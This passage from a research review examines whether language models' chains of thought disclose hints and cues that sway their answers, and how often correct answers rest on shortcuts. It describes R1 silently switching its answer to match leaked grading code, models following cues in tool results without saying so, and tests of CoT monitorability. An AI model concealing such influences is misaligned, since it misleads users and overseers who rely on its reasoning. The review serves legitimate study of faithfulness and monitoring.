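One transcript shows why judges disagree about disclosure. R1 had to choose the next step for a mentally competent 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin. The prompt contained leaked code that accepted only option B, to seek a legal guardian. In its reasoning, R1 repeatedly favoured option C, which lets her refuse. It mentioned the code several times, noted that it shouldn't rely on the code, and concluded with C. But its final answer was B, with a long justification that left out the code. Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as disclosure because R1 had mentioned the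 code in its reasoning and then abandoned its own conclusion. Claude 3 Opus didn't, because R1 had argued against using the code.

Anthropic had written in the documentation for some recent models that this kind of test no longer worked because the models rarely used the hints. In the rerun, every Claude model tested still followed some wrong hints, though the newer ones did so less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But users can see only a summary of the newest closed models' reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned a hint that the summary left out.

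### Cues in messages and cues in tool results

A model working as an agent also reads emails, files and web pages, any of which can contain a cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of a cue affects disclosure. They ran 15 open models on their benchmark, FACE-Eval, which has 5,000 prompts with a cue and 100 without.

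The cues reveal a user's preferences. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue shows whether the user leans liberal or conservative. The same text appears in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. The cue can be direct, such as a short summary of the user's views, or indirect, such as a set of emails from which the model has to infer them. The scenarios have no single right answer, so following the cue isn't an error.

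The scoring asks for more than a mention. The reasoning has to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. The main measure is then

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of a model's answers follow the cue and 40% of those record the decision, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

All 15 models were less likely to state in their reasoning that they were following the cue when it came from a tool than when it came from the user, and when it was indirect than when it was direct. Silent adoption, in which a model follows the cue without saying so, was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. Gema and colleagues also tried instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, which narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in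 four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption of cues in user messages increased.

The first of the two steps is weaker here than in the tests with hints. Each scenario has cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue and took a side would match it about half the time. Answers matched the cue in 58% of cases when it was a direct summary in the user's message and in 43% when it was indirect material from a tool. Gema and colleagues count only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. This reduces coincidental matches, but some may remain because a model can take a firm position in one run and not in another.

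Coincidences could also produce some of the gap. When an answer matches a preference by accident, there is no decision to record in the reasoning. If models ignored tool results more often, silent adoption would look more common there even if the models disclosed every real influence. The GPT-OSS models are a clearer case of undisclosed influence because they often followed the cues and seldom recorded the decision.

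When Gema and colleagues raised the effort setting of the GPT-OSS models, the models stated the decision to follow the cue more often in their reasoning, while the share of answers that followed it barely changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't consistently improve with more reasoning. The improvement in GPT-OSS may not reflect more faithful reasoning, because longer texts give the judge more chances to find a sentence that states the decision.

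### When the answer takes shape

Testers can also look for a cue's influence in reasoning that doesn't mention it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought, 20 for each kind of cue, in which R1-14B reached the planted wrong answer without mentioning the false sentence. They used only questions where the cue had raised the frequency of the planted answer by more than 20 percentage points.

The researchers cut each text at every fourth sentence and placed the part before the cut under the same question, without the false sentence that served as the cue. R1-14B then finished the reasoning 30 times from each cut. The method resembles activation patching, but it copies text from one run to another instead of activations. Because the question no longer contains the cue, any increase in how often the model gives the planted answer has to come from the copied text.

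With false evidence, the probability of the planted answer reached 50% at a median of 0.35 of the way through the reasoning, compared with 0.72 for a bare answer. This may be because the model can use an invented clinical finding in its argument from the start, whereas a bare answer gives it nothing to argue from and may only affect which conclusion it picks.

But the experiment has no control that uses reasoning from clean questions. Any chain of thought points more clearly to its answer as it nears the end, so some of the late rise may have nothing to do with the cue. The 40 texts are also unusual, since at least 81% of R1-14B's chains of thought mentioned the cue.

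Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, measured how soon small models settle on an answer. After each step of the reasoning, they forced the model to answer at once and recorded the probability *p* of every possible next token. Their confidence score is

confidence = Σ *p* log *p*

The score is 0 if the model is certain and falls as the probability spreads across tokens. Two equally likely tokens give −0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives −0.06. The researchers then summarised the scores over the whole chain of thought, so a model that becomes confident early gets a higher total.

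The experiments compared shortcut reasoning with ordinary reasoning in three settings. In the first, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was right. In the second, the model had learned in training that the prompt contained the answer, for example as the question's number. In the third, training had rewarded a particular kind of wrong answer, such as any number divisible by 5. Confidence tended to rise earlier when the model took the shortcut. The table shows how well the score separated the two kinds of reasoning in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

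| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's answer in the prompt | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Hidden answer learned in training | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Wrong answers rewarded in training | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

In the first two settings the hint is correct, so the model reaches the right answer by a shortcut, a case the next section covers. The researchers labelled a response as shortcut reasoning if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. On hard questions, that can also happen by luck, so some labels may be wrong.

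The two studies measured different things, which could explain why they seem to disagree about bare answers. Zhang and colleagues found early confidence after a professor's answer, while in Linzmayer and Elhadad's medical study, support for the planted answer grew late. Zhang and colleagues left the hint in the prompt while they tested the model's confidence, so the hint could affect the answer directly. Linzmayer and Elhadad removed it and measured only the effect of the written text. Both results would follow if a model settled on a hinted answer early but still wrote several paragraphs that barely supported it.

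### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Is Not Explainability*, object to treating a chain of thought as an explanation of how a model reached its answer. They found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers treated it this way, despite growing evidence that a chain of thought often differs from the model's actual decision process. Much of that evidence comes from tests with hints.

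Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that these tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's answer results from far more calculations than a few paragraphs can describe, so the text may leave out the hint and still contain reasoning that the model used. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a text can mention a hint that didn't affect the answer.

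In one experiment, researchers took chains of thought that had failed the usual test, replaced the whole text with three dots, and asked the model for the answer again. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one. The hint was still in the prompt, so in the remaining cases the model gave the hinted answer without needing the reasoning.

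Another experiment split a hint's effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through the written reasoning. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 5% when the model sees the question without the hint, along with the reasoning it wrote for that version. If adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 25%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. The indirect effect is any increase from leaving the hint out but substituting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects in all of the small models they tested with a professor's hint, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The medical study found something similar when it moved reasoning that didn't mention the hint to questions without the hint.

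This is good evidence that the text isn't always a justification added after the model has decided. But if a hint has shaped an argument without appearing in it, the argument looks like independent support for the answer, and the reader has no reason to discount it.

Their other main result is weaker. They sampled many responses and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains of thought would mention the hint. For the small model Gemma 3 4B with a professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that most omissions come from limited space. But the chance of at least one mention can only rise with more attempts. A model that mentioned the hint at random in just 13% of attempts would also reach about 89% after 16, yet someone reading a single response would usually see no mention of it. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts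 made almost no difference to the small models.

The paper's judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When the researchers repeated the first experiment on texts that contained no words from the hint, their conclusions held.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, insert a flawed argument instead of a hint at the start of a model's reasoning and check whether it changes the later reasoning or the answer. They also require each part of the output to support the same position or explain why the position changed. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs from 12 open models were unfaithful, mostly because they switched position without explanation. R1's answer about the woman who refused insulin would fail for the same reason.

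### Omission without deceit

Leaving a hint out of the final answer doesn't show that a model is hiding it. *Lie to Me* reports that the hint's keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But a final answer is usually a summary for the user, so a model may leave out the hint as it leaves out most of its working, and the hint was still visible in the reasoning.

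A model may also leave a hint out of its reasoning without meaning to hide it. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* points out that a model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to recall next or whether to check a step. A hint can tilt each choice slightly towards one answer. The model never has to decide to follow the hint, so there may be no decision for it to conceal.

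R1's insulin answer comes closer to concealment, since R1 had noted the code, concluded C, and then defended B with arguments it had rejected. But one transcript can't show why it did this. To establish deceit, we would need evidence that the omission serves a purpose, for example that a model discloses hints freely unless disclosure would put it at a disadvantage.

Gema and colleagues tested whether models wrote differently when told that a monitoring system would review their reasoning. The gap in silent adoption between tool results and user messages changed by at most 7 points in any model, and it narrowed more often than it widened. This does not support the idea that the models were hiding the cues from a reader, although they may have disbelieved or ignored the message about monitoring.

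### Hints that hand over the answer

Most of these hints state the answer, so a model can use them without writing anything down. But dangerous behaviour may require planning, and a model that needs to write out its plan can't easily keep it out of the text. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and found that Gemini models omitted hints mostly on easy tasks.

Dhoot, in *LLM CoTs Remain Monitorable*, repeated the test on 11 models from six families. All of them followed simple hints without mentioning them more often than they chose the same option without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hint required a calculation, the models chose the hinted option about as rarely as they did without a hint. Because they hardly used complex hints at all, the result shows that they seldom used them silently, but not that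 they would disclose one whenever they used it.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws on the same distinction to suggest treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model with long tasks. The text then only has to contain enough for a monitor to notice dangerous behaviour, even if it doesn't record every influence.

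That defence is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. It is weaker for the errors in this report, since following a function's name or an expert's opinion takes no planning. Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, though at fairly low rates.

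Direct tests of monitoring give mixed results. Linzmayer and Elhadad used GPT-4.1 mini to look for medical answers that a false sentence had swayed, with a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean answers. When it read GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, it caught 46% of the swayed answers, and 78% after the researchers described what to look for. It caught at most 32% when it read the final responses instead, whichever model wrote them. The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers wrote the description after studying the same data.

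In FACE-Eval, by contrast, reading the reasoning hardly helped a stronger monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score rose by at most 0.02 for cues in user messages and did not detectably improve for cues in tool results. The medical monitor also did worse on silent cases than on disclosed ones, whether it read the reasoning or the final response.

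## Right answers reached by a shortcut

Sorting errors by cue ignores the answers a model gets right, and some of those may come from the same shortcut. On code with accurate names, Model A from the first section would score 96% even if it could trace only 60% of the functions. Its accuracy would overstate its ability, and there would be just four errors to sort. Testers could expose the shortcut with misleading names, but only if they already suspected that the model relies on names. Researchers have therefore also asked models what rule they used, had judges read their working, and questioned them about intermediate steps.

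### Grid puzzles solved with an unintended rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models to state their rules for solving ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is similar to ARC, a well-known test of abstract reasoning, but easier.

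In the text version, a digit from 0 to 9 stands for each colour. The digits are arbitrary labels, but a model can still treat them as numbers. In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 stated a different rule: find the values that appear least often, sort them numerically, and return the second smallest, or the only value if there is just one. This rule fits the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test grid.

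In the row 1, 4, 7, every value appears once, and the second smallest, 4, is also in the middle. In the row 4, 1, 7, the middle colour is 1, but Claude's rule still gives 4.

The researchers labelled a rule "intended" if it used the concept behind the puzzle, "unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. The table shows which rules accompanied correct grids. The models could run Python code.

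| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| o3, images | 29% | 70% | 19% | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 58% | 6% | 33% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 79% | 4% | 18% | 0% |
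| People, images | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

When given the text version of the puzzles, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it produced both a correct grid and the intended rule on only 55% of the puzzles. For people, the figure is between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of their unclassified rules were the intended ones.

The comparison isn't quite even, because people saw images and had no digits to exploit. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they had to work from the text.

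Accuracy scoring did penalise unintended rules to some extent. The published percentages imply that o3's grid was correct about 96% of the time when its rule was intended and 55% when its rule was unintended. Some of the test grids therefore already work as conflict items for these rules.

With images, accuracy instead understated how well the models grasped the intended rule. They stated the rule more often than they produced the correct grid (40% against 29% for o3, and 24% against 6% for Gemini). They often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so many of their wrong answers came from poor vision rather than from missing the concept. All three models are now out of date.

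### Solutions judged by their working

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts in solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They count a solution as "hacked" if it reaches the correct answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut in place of the reasoning the problem is designed to test, and doesn't establish the answer some other way. A technique that is valid in one solution can be a hack in another.

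Ren and colleagues compare two solutions to chemistry problems, calling one clean and the other hacked. Both identify a metal salt by trying candidates. The clean solution first derives an equation from the given masses, then tries iron and uses the equation to rule out the alternatives. The hacked one recalls thallium sulfate and checks that it has the stated metal content of 81%, but never calculates the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%).

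A panel of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) judged the solutions by majority vote. The judges were given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. No model judged its own work, so a verdict on a panel member's solution required the other two to agree.

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad-level problems, and 37.4% of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. These rates include several weak or older models. With only the strongest current version from each family, the olympiad rate falls to 16.1% and the Humanity's Last Exam rate to 26.3%.

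All of these rates include wrong answers, even though the definition applies only to right ones. Among correct answers to the olympiad-level and Last Exam problems, the panel flagged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Leaving out flagged answers can change which model ranks first. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 48.1% to Kimi K3's 46.9%, but Kimi K3 had more unflagged correct answers (41.7% against 38.0%).

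Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) used a narrower criterion in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* and found far fewer invalid solutions. They examined 237 solutions by three leading models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a false step, but the argument for the answer failed in only two of these. In the other 22, the model later corrected the error, or the error concerned a side issue or didn't affect the result.

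One of the two failures was on a question about whether the resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is placed on a violin's bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The answer was right, but only because the mute's added mass lowers the resonance frequency too.

The two studies differ mainly in what they count. Yeadon and colleagues looked for false statements, and they didn't count a plausible claim as false just because the model hadn't justified it. Ren and colleagues would flag a solution that recalls a correct formula where it should derive one. Recalled formulas make up about two thirds of their physics cases. In one, which need not contain any false statement, a model got stuck finding the shape of a hanging elastic rope and wrote that it remembered the answer was a parabola.

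### Whether searching or guessing is a fault

In their standard prompt, Ren and colleagues asked models to solve each problem step by step and show their full reasoning, but didn't forbid searching or guessing. The judges, however, were told that the expected method was a principled derivation, so a model could break a rule that wasn't in its prompt.

Ren and colleagues' main example of a hack is also open to dispute. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, listed the primes near it, and multiplied runs of six until one gave the right product. A number has only one prime factorisation, so this match proves the answer, although Ren and colleagues object that it shows only that the candidate has the given product. Unlike a shortcut, the method would also work on any other problem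 of this kind.

By contrast, the model only weakly checked its guess on another problem, which asks for the longest possible tour of 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as known, tested it on 4, 6 and 8 points, and then used it for 1,038. Many formulas fit three small cases but fail on larger ones, so the answer depended on the pattern continuing. The thallium solution falls between these two cases because it left out rival salts that two more short calculations would have ruled out.

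Sometimes the shortcut reflects a flaw in the test. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* discusses a contest question about how many triples of whole numbers up to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. The question is hard to solve by hand, but a short Python script can count the triples. A model that runs the script has answered the question properly, but its score doesn't measure the skill the contest was meant to test. Epoch AI recommends disregarding scores on such contests when models can run code.

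Testers can design problems to rule out guessing. A contributor to the FrontierMath benchmark, commenting on the 2025 forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, says that making answers hard to guess is a critical constraint when writing problems, and that the benchmark's problems vary greatly in how guessable they are. The post itself recommends asking for proofs instead of numbers.

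Testers can also tell the model that it must derive its answer. Ren and colleagues tried four prompts that demanded a derivation and let models decline to answer. Under the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and models declined 22.5% of the time. About 5 of the 8 lost points came from solutions the panel would have flagged and the other 3 from solutions it would not have, so the prompt also suppressed some sound work. The mildest prompt lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, and the share of correct, unflagged answers stayed about the same. On the hardest problems, then, models rarely replaced a forbidden shortcut with a derivation, which suggests that they usually couldn't find one.

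### Correct outputs with wrong intermediate values

For code, testers can check intermediate steps without a judge, because running the program shows the value of every variable at every step. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 255 working programs for 60 problems. They asked models for the programs' outputs and, separately, for intermediate values, such as a running total after the second pass through a loop.

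The table gives the share of problems where a model got every output right for every version of the program, and the share of intermediate questions it answered correctly.

| | Outputs, answering directly | Intermediate values, answering directly | Outputs, with chain of thought | Intermediate values, with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 88% | 65% |
| o3 | 84% | 10% | 82% | 68% |
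| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56% | 68% | 65% | 65% |
| Claude 4.5 | 66% | 62% | 68% | 64% |

Gao and colleagues call the pattern in the first two rows superficial execution. These averages alone don't show how often a right output and a wrong intermediate value occurred on the same problem, but their other figures give a lower bound. With chain of thought, GPT-5 got all the outputs right on 88% of problems but answered every intermediate question correctly on only 26%. It therefore combined correct outputs with at least one wrong intermediate value on at least 62% of problems.

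GPT-5 may still have reached those outputs without a shortcut. One of the paper's example programs loops through a list and adds up the squares of the even numbers. A model that recognises what the loop does can calculate 4 + 16 + 36 = 56 directly, without tracking the total after each pass. This method is legitimate as long as the program does what it appears to do, which is always the case in this benchmark because the researchers kept only programs that passed their tests.

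The very low scores for direct answers are also suspicious. Some questions ask only whether a condition is true or false, yet o3 got about 10% right on the questions that involve logic. It may have misunderstood the questions or answered in the wrong format. DeepSeek-V3.2 did much better on the same questions but got fewer outputs right than o3, which is hard to explain if the intermediate questions measure how well a model executes code.

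### Disagreement over the labels

Except for the code questions, these methods depend on someone judging a rule or a solution. Kappa in the table is Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | What the judges decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Beger and colleagues | Whether a rule was intended, unintended or incorrect | 85% between pairs of people (kappa 0.70) |
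| Ren and colleagues | Whether a solution was hacked | 75% between the panel and experts |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Whether a solution contained an error | 79% between physicists and a debate between models |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Which step was the first error | 51% between the same two groups |
| Gao and colleagues | Whether an intermediate question was valid | Kappa 0.86 between experts |

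The panel agreed with the experts 75% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them about 65% of the time, because the experts called that share of the solutions clean. In chemistry, the panel did slightly worse than such a judge would have (65% against 67%). Overall, the panel missed 39% of the solutions that experts considered hacked and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because misses were more common than false alarms, but this may not hold for every model. Only one expert labelled each solution, so agreement between experts could not be measured.

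Models also often miss errors in solutions that reach the correct answer. Eight models checked the solutions that Yeadon and colleagues had collected, and they caught only about half of the 24 that had a correct answer but a false step. Giving the models the correct answer didn't raise this rate, though it helped them a great deal with solutions whose answers were wrong.

Even perfect labels would describe only what a model wrote, which may not be how it reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases. But in the row 1, 4, 7, both "take the middle colour" and Claude's rule give 4, so a match can't show which one the model used. Rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rule received the same label all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles.

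Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, replaced the judge with a program that checked every step. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems for which the program had the correct quantities for each step. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid working. More than half of these invalid solutions had correct arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

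Another of their experiments shows that invalid working may reveal little about the answer. They trained models on working copied from unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid solution, but they still correctly answered 82% of problems of the same lengths as those in training, mostly the shorter ones. The models must have computed many of those answers in some way that their working didn't describe.

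### Testing the shortcut directly

Testers can use a conflict item without a stated rule or a judge. For the puzzle about the middle colour, they could keep the demonstrations and make the test row 4, 1, 7. An answer of 4 would then match Claude's rule, and an answer of 1 would match the intended rule. They could also replace the questions about intermediate values with buggy lookalikes of standard programs, such as the counterfeit bracket checker.

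Beger and colleagues ran a test that also needs no explanation from the model. They replaced the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as ? and &, leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. These drops may not reflect a shortcut, because the symbols may just be harder to read, as with meaningless names in code, and there is no particular answer that a shortcut would produce. Changing which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the notation familiar while disrupting any rule based on numerical order.

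Conflict items also separate weak checks from conclusive ones. If the chemistry problem gave a metal content of 87%, a model that first thought of thallium sulfate would see that it didn't fit and could reach the right answer by trying thallium carbonate next, although a judge might still object to the method. A model that trusted a formula because it fitted three small cases would fail when the pattern broke.

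A conflict item can't show how a model reached an answer it has already given, and someone has to think of the shortcut before writing one. Few testers would have thought of sorting the least common colours by number and taking the second smallest. They can write a puzzle that detects this rule because Claude stated it.

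## How the scores compare on the same data

Earlier sections used several scores to measure a cue's influence: lost accuracy, the share of answers that match the cue, the share of errors that match it, and ratios such as the shape bias. These scores are easier to compare on an invented model, because its true reliance on the cue is known.

### A model with three settings

Suppose a model follows the cue on a proportion *s* of questions. On the rest, it ignores the cue and has probability *p* of answering correctly. When it gets one of these wrong, it picks the cue answer by chance with probability *g*. The table gives the resulting rates for *s* = 0.3, *p* = 0.8 and *g* = 1/3.

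| | Correct | Cue-consistent error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict items | (1 − *s*)*p* = 56.0% | *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)*g* = 34.7% | (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *g*) = 9.3% |
| Neutral items | *p* = 80.0% | (1 − *p*)*g* = 6.7% | (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*) = 13.3% |
| Aligned items | *s* + (1 − *s*)*p* = 86.0% | none, as the cue is right | (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) = 14.0% |

On conflict items, the model follows the cue 30% of the time. It works out an answer to the other 70% and gets four fifths of those right, which is 56% of all conflict items. The remaining 14% are ordinary mistakes, a third of which happen to match the cue.

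Here are the scores for this model and for a weaker one that follows the cue just as often but has a *p* of only 0.5:

| | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral accuracy minus conflict accuracy | 24.0 points | 15.0 points |
| The same loss as a share of neutral accuracy | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Aligned accuracy minus conflict accuracy | 30.0 points | 30.0 points |
| Raw adoption (all answers that match the cue) | 34.7% | 41.7% |
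| Cue share of errors | 78.8% | 64.1% |
| Correct answers ÷ (correct + cue answers) | 61.8% | 45.7% |

Only the second and third rows equal *s* in both columns. The plain loss of accuracy is *s* × *p*, so it is smaller for the weaker model, which has fewer right answers to lose. Raw adoption is higher for the weaker model because it gives the cue answer by chance more often. The weaker model's cue share of errors is lower because it makes more errors that the cue did not cause.

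The last row uses the shape-bias formula with the correct answer in place of the shape. This score makes the weaker model look more attracted to the cue. Even with *s* = 0, the two models would score 92% and 75%.

The third row needs no neutral items, so it works for tests with only aligned and conflict items. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports accuracy on syllogisms where logic agrees with common belief and on others where it doesn't. Llama 3.2 3B scored 82.0% and 35.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.6% and 57.7%. Under the third row's model, *s* is about 47% for Llama 3.2 3B and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing conflict accuracy by 1 − *s* gives *p*, which is 66% for both. Llama 3.2 3B's higher accuracy when logic and belief agree would then come entirely from following belief more often.

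### Lost accuracy and extra cue answers

With neutral items, testers can estimate *s* in two ways. One uses lost accuracy:

*s* = 1 − (conflict accuracy / neutral accuracy) = 1 − 56/80 = 0.30

The other uses the increase in cue answers. If *b* is the rate of cue answers on neutral items, then

*s* = (conflict cue rate − *b*) / (1 − *b*) = (34.7 − 6.7) / (100 − 6.7) = 0.30

The division is necessary because a model that would have given the cue answer anyway can't visibly switch to it.

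The second formula helps with the multiple-choice audit, where the raw and neutral-conditioned rates ranked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in opposite orders. For GPT-5.4, *b* is about 6% (one ninth of the 54% of questions it missed without a cue), so its raw rate of 21.4% gives *s* = 16%. Claude's *s* is also 16%, but that figure is less certain because many of its replies were invalid.

### Distraction and direction

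The two estimates agree for the invented model because its cue only steers it towards a particular answer. A real cue can also distract a model, causing mistakes without steering it towards any particular answer.

Suppose another model also falls from 80% to 56%, but 14.7% of its answers on conflict items match the cue and 29.3% are other errors. Lost accuracy again gives *s* = 30%. A third of the model's errors match the cue, the same share as on neutral items, so nothing suggests that the cue caused any of them. The second formula gives 9%, which is also too high, because a model that makes more mistakes of every kind gives the cue answer by chance more often.

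A third estimate allows for this:

*s* = cue-consistent errors − other errors × *g* / (1 − *g*)

When *g* is 1/3, testers should expect one accidental match for every two other errors. Subtracting those expected matches gives 34.7 − 4.7 = 30% for the original model and 14.7 − 14.7 = 0% for the distracted one.

The early test of Codex with contradictory function names shows both effects. Lost accuracy puts *s* at about 95% wherever the name appeared, though far fewer programs matched the name when it stood above the description than when it stood inside it. (Codex made no errors without a name, so its results give no estimate of *g*, but few faulty programs would match the name by accident.)

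In their study of renamed code, Shen and colleagues separately tested which way the outputs moved and found that they often moved towards the meanings of the misleading names.

### Process dissociation

Psychologists faced the same problem in memory research. People may recognise a word from an earlier list because they recollect seeing it, or only because it feels familiar. *Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026) describes how Larry Jacoby separated the two in 1991 with a method called process dissociation.

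In one of Jacoby's experiments, people read some words and solved anagrams of others, then heard a second set of words. In one test, they had to answer "old" to any word from either phase, and in another, only to words they had heard. If a word had appeared as an anagram, recollection and familiarity both favour "old" in the first test. In the second, familiarity still favours "old", but a person who recollects the anagram will reject the word.

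If *R* is the probability of recollection, *F* is the probability that the word feels familiar, and the two are independent, then

"old" in the first test = *R* + (1 − *R*)*F*

"old" in the second test = (1 − *R*)*F*

Subtracting the rate of "old" answers in the second test from the rate in the first gives *R*. If people answer "old" 80% of the time in the first test and 30% in the second, *R* is 0.5 and *F* is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The first test works like a set of aligned items and the second like a set of conflict items.

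The Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word, fits the method even more directly. The word "red" is an aligned item when printed in red ink and a conflict item when printed in blue. Stephen Lindsay and Jacoby made people answer before a deadline so that they would make enough errors to analyse. Their estimate for word reading corresponds to *s*, and their estimate for colour naming to *p*. When most trials were aligned, the estimates were 0.56 for the word and 0.84 for the colour. When most were conflict trials, the word estimate fell to 0.30 and the colour estimate changed little, to 0.88. People had apparently learned to resist the word without getting better at seeing the colour.

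*CogBattery* (2026) compared language models with people on a text version of the Stroop task and counted how often each gave the word itself as the answer:

| | Correct, aligned | Correct, conflict | Answered with the word, conflict | Other errors, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% | 6.9% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

For the language models, *s* calculated from the gap in accuracy is 37%, almost the same as the share of word answers. Other errors on conflict items (6.9%) were no more common than errors on aligned items (7.4%), so there is no sign of distraction. For people, other errors rose slightly, from 2.4% to 3.3%, so conflict may also have distracted them a little. The model figures are averages over many models, and the difference from people was much smaller among models with at least 27 billion parameters.

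### Whether the cue or the reasoning comes first

The invented model is a small *multinomial processing tree*, a diagram in which each fork is a step that succeeds or fails with some probability. As *From structure to sequence* explains, researchers multiply the probabilities along each branch, then add up the branches that end in the same response. Two branches end in the cue answer. In the first, the model follows the cue, with a probability of 0.3. In the second, it doesn't follow the cue (0.7), makes a mistake (0.2) and lands on the cue answer (1/3), which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 × 1/3. Adding the two gives a 34.7% chance of the cue answer.

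Psychologists have used such a tree for the bat-and-ball puzzle. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* describes models by Böckenholt and by Campitelli and Gerrans in which everyone first thinks of 10 cents. People who don't check that answer give it, while those who do must then do the algebra, and they give some other wrong answer if they fail. This is the *s*, *p*, *g* model with *g* set to zero. With this model, the figures for davinci-003 on the 150 new puzzles give an *s* of 80% and a *p* of 25%. The instruction to use algebra lowered *s* to 29% and raised *p* to 39%.

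The order of the forks matters. The invented model meets the cue first and reasons only if it doesn't follow the cue. Another model might reason first and use the cue only when reasoning fails. Suppose this second model reasons successfully on 56% of questions, follows the cue on 68% of the remainder, and guesses wrongly on the rest. With *g* = 1/3, it gets the same results as the invented model on both conflict and aligned items, so no number of such items could distinguish the two.

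Neutral items can separate shortcut reliance from plain error, as they could for Model A in the first section. On these items, which lack the cue, the first model scores 80% and the second scores 56%.

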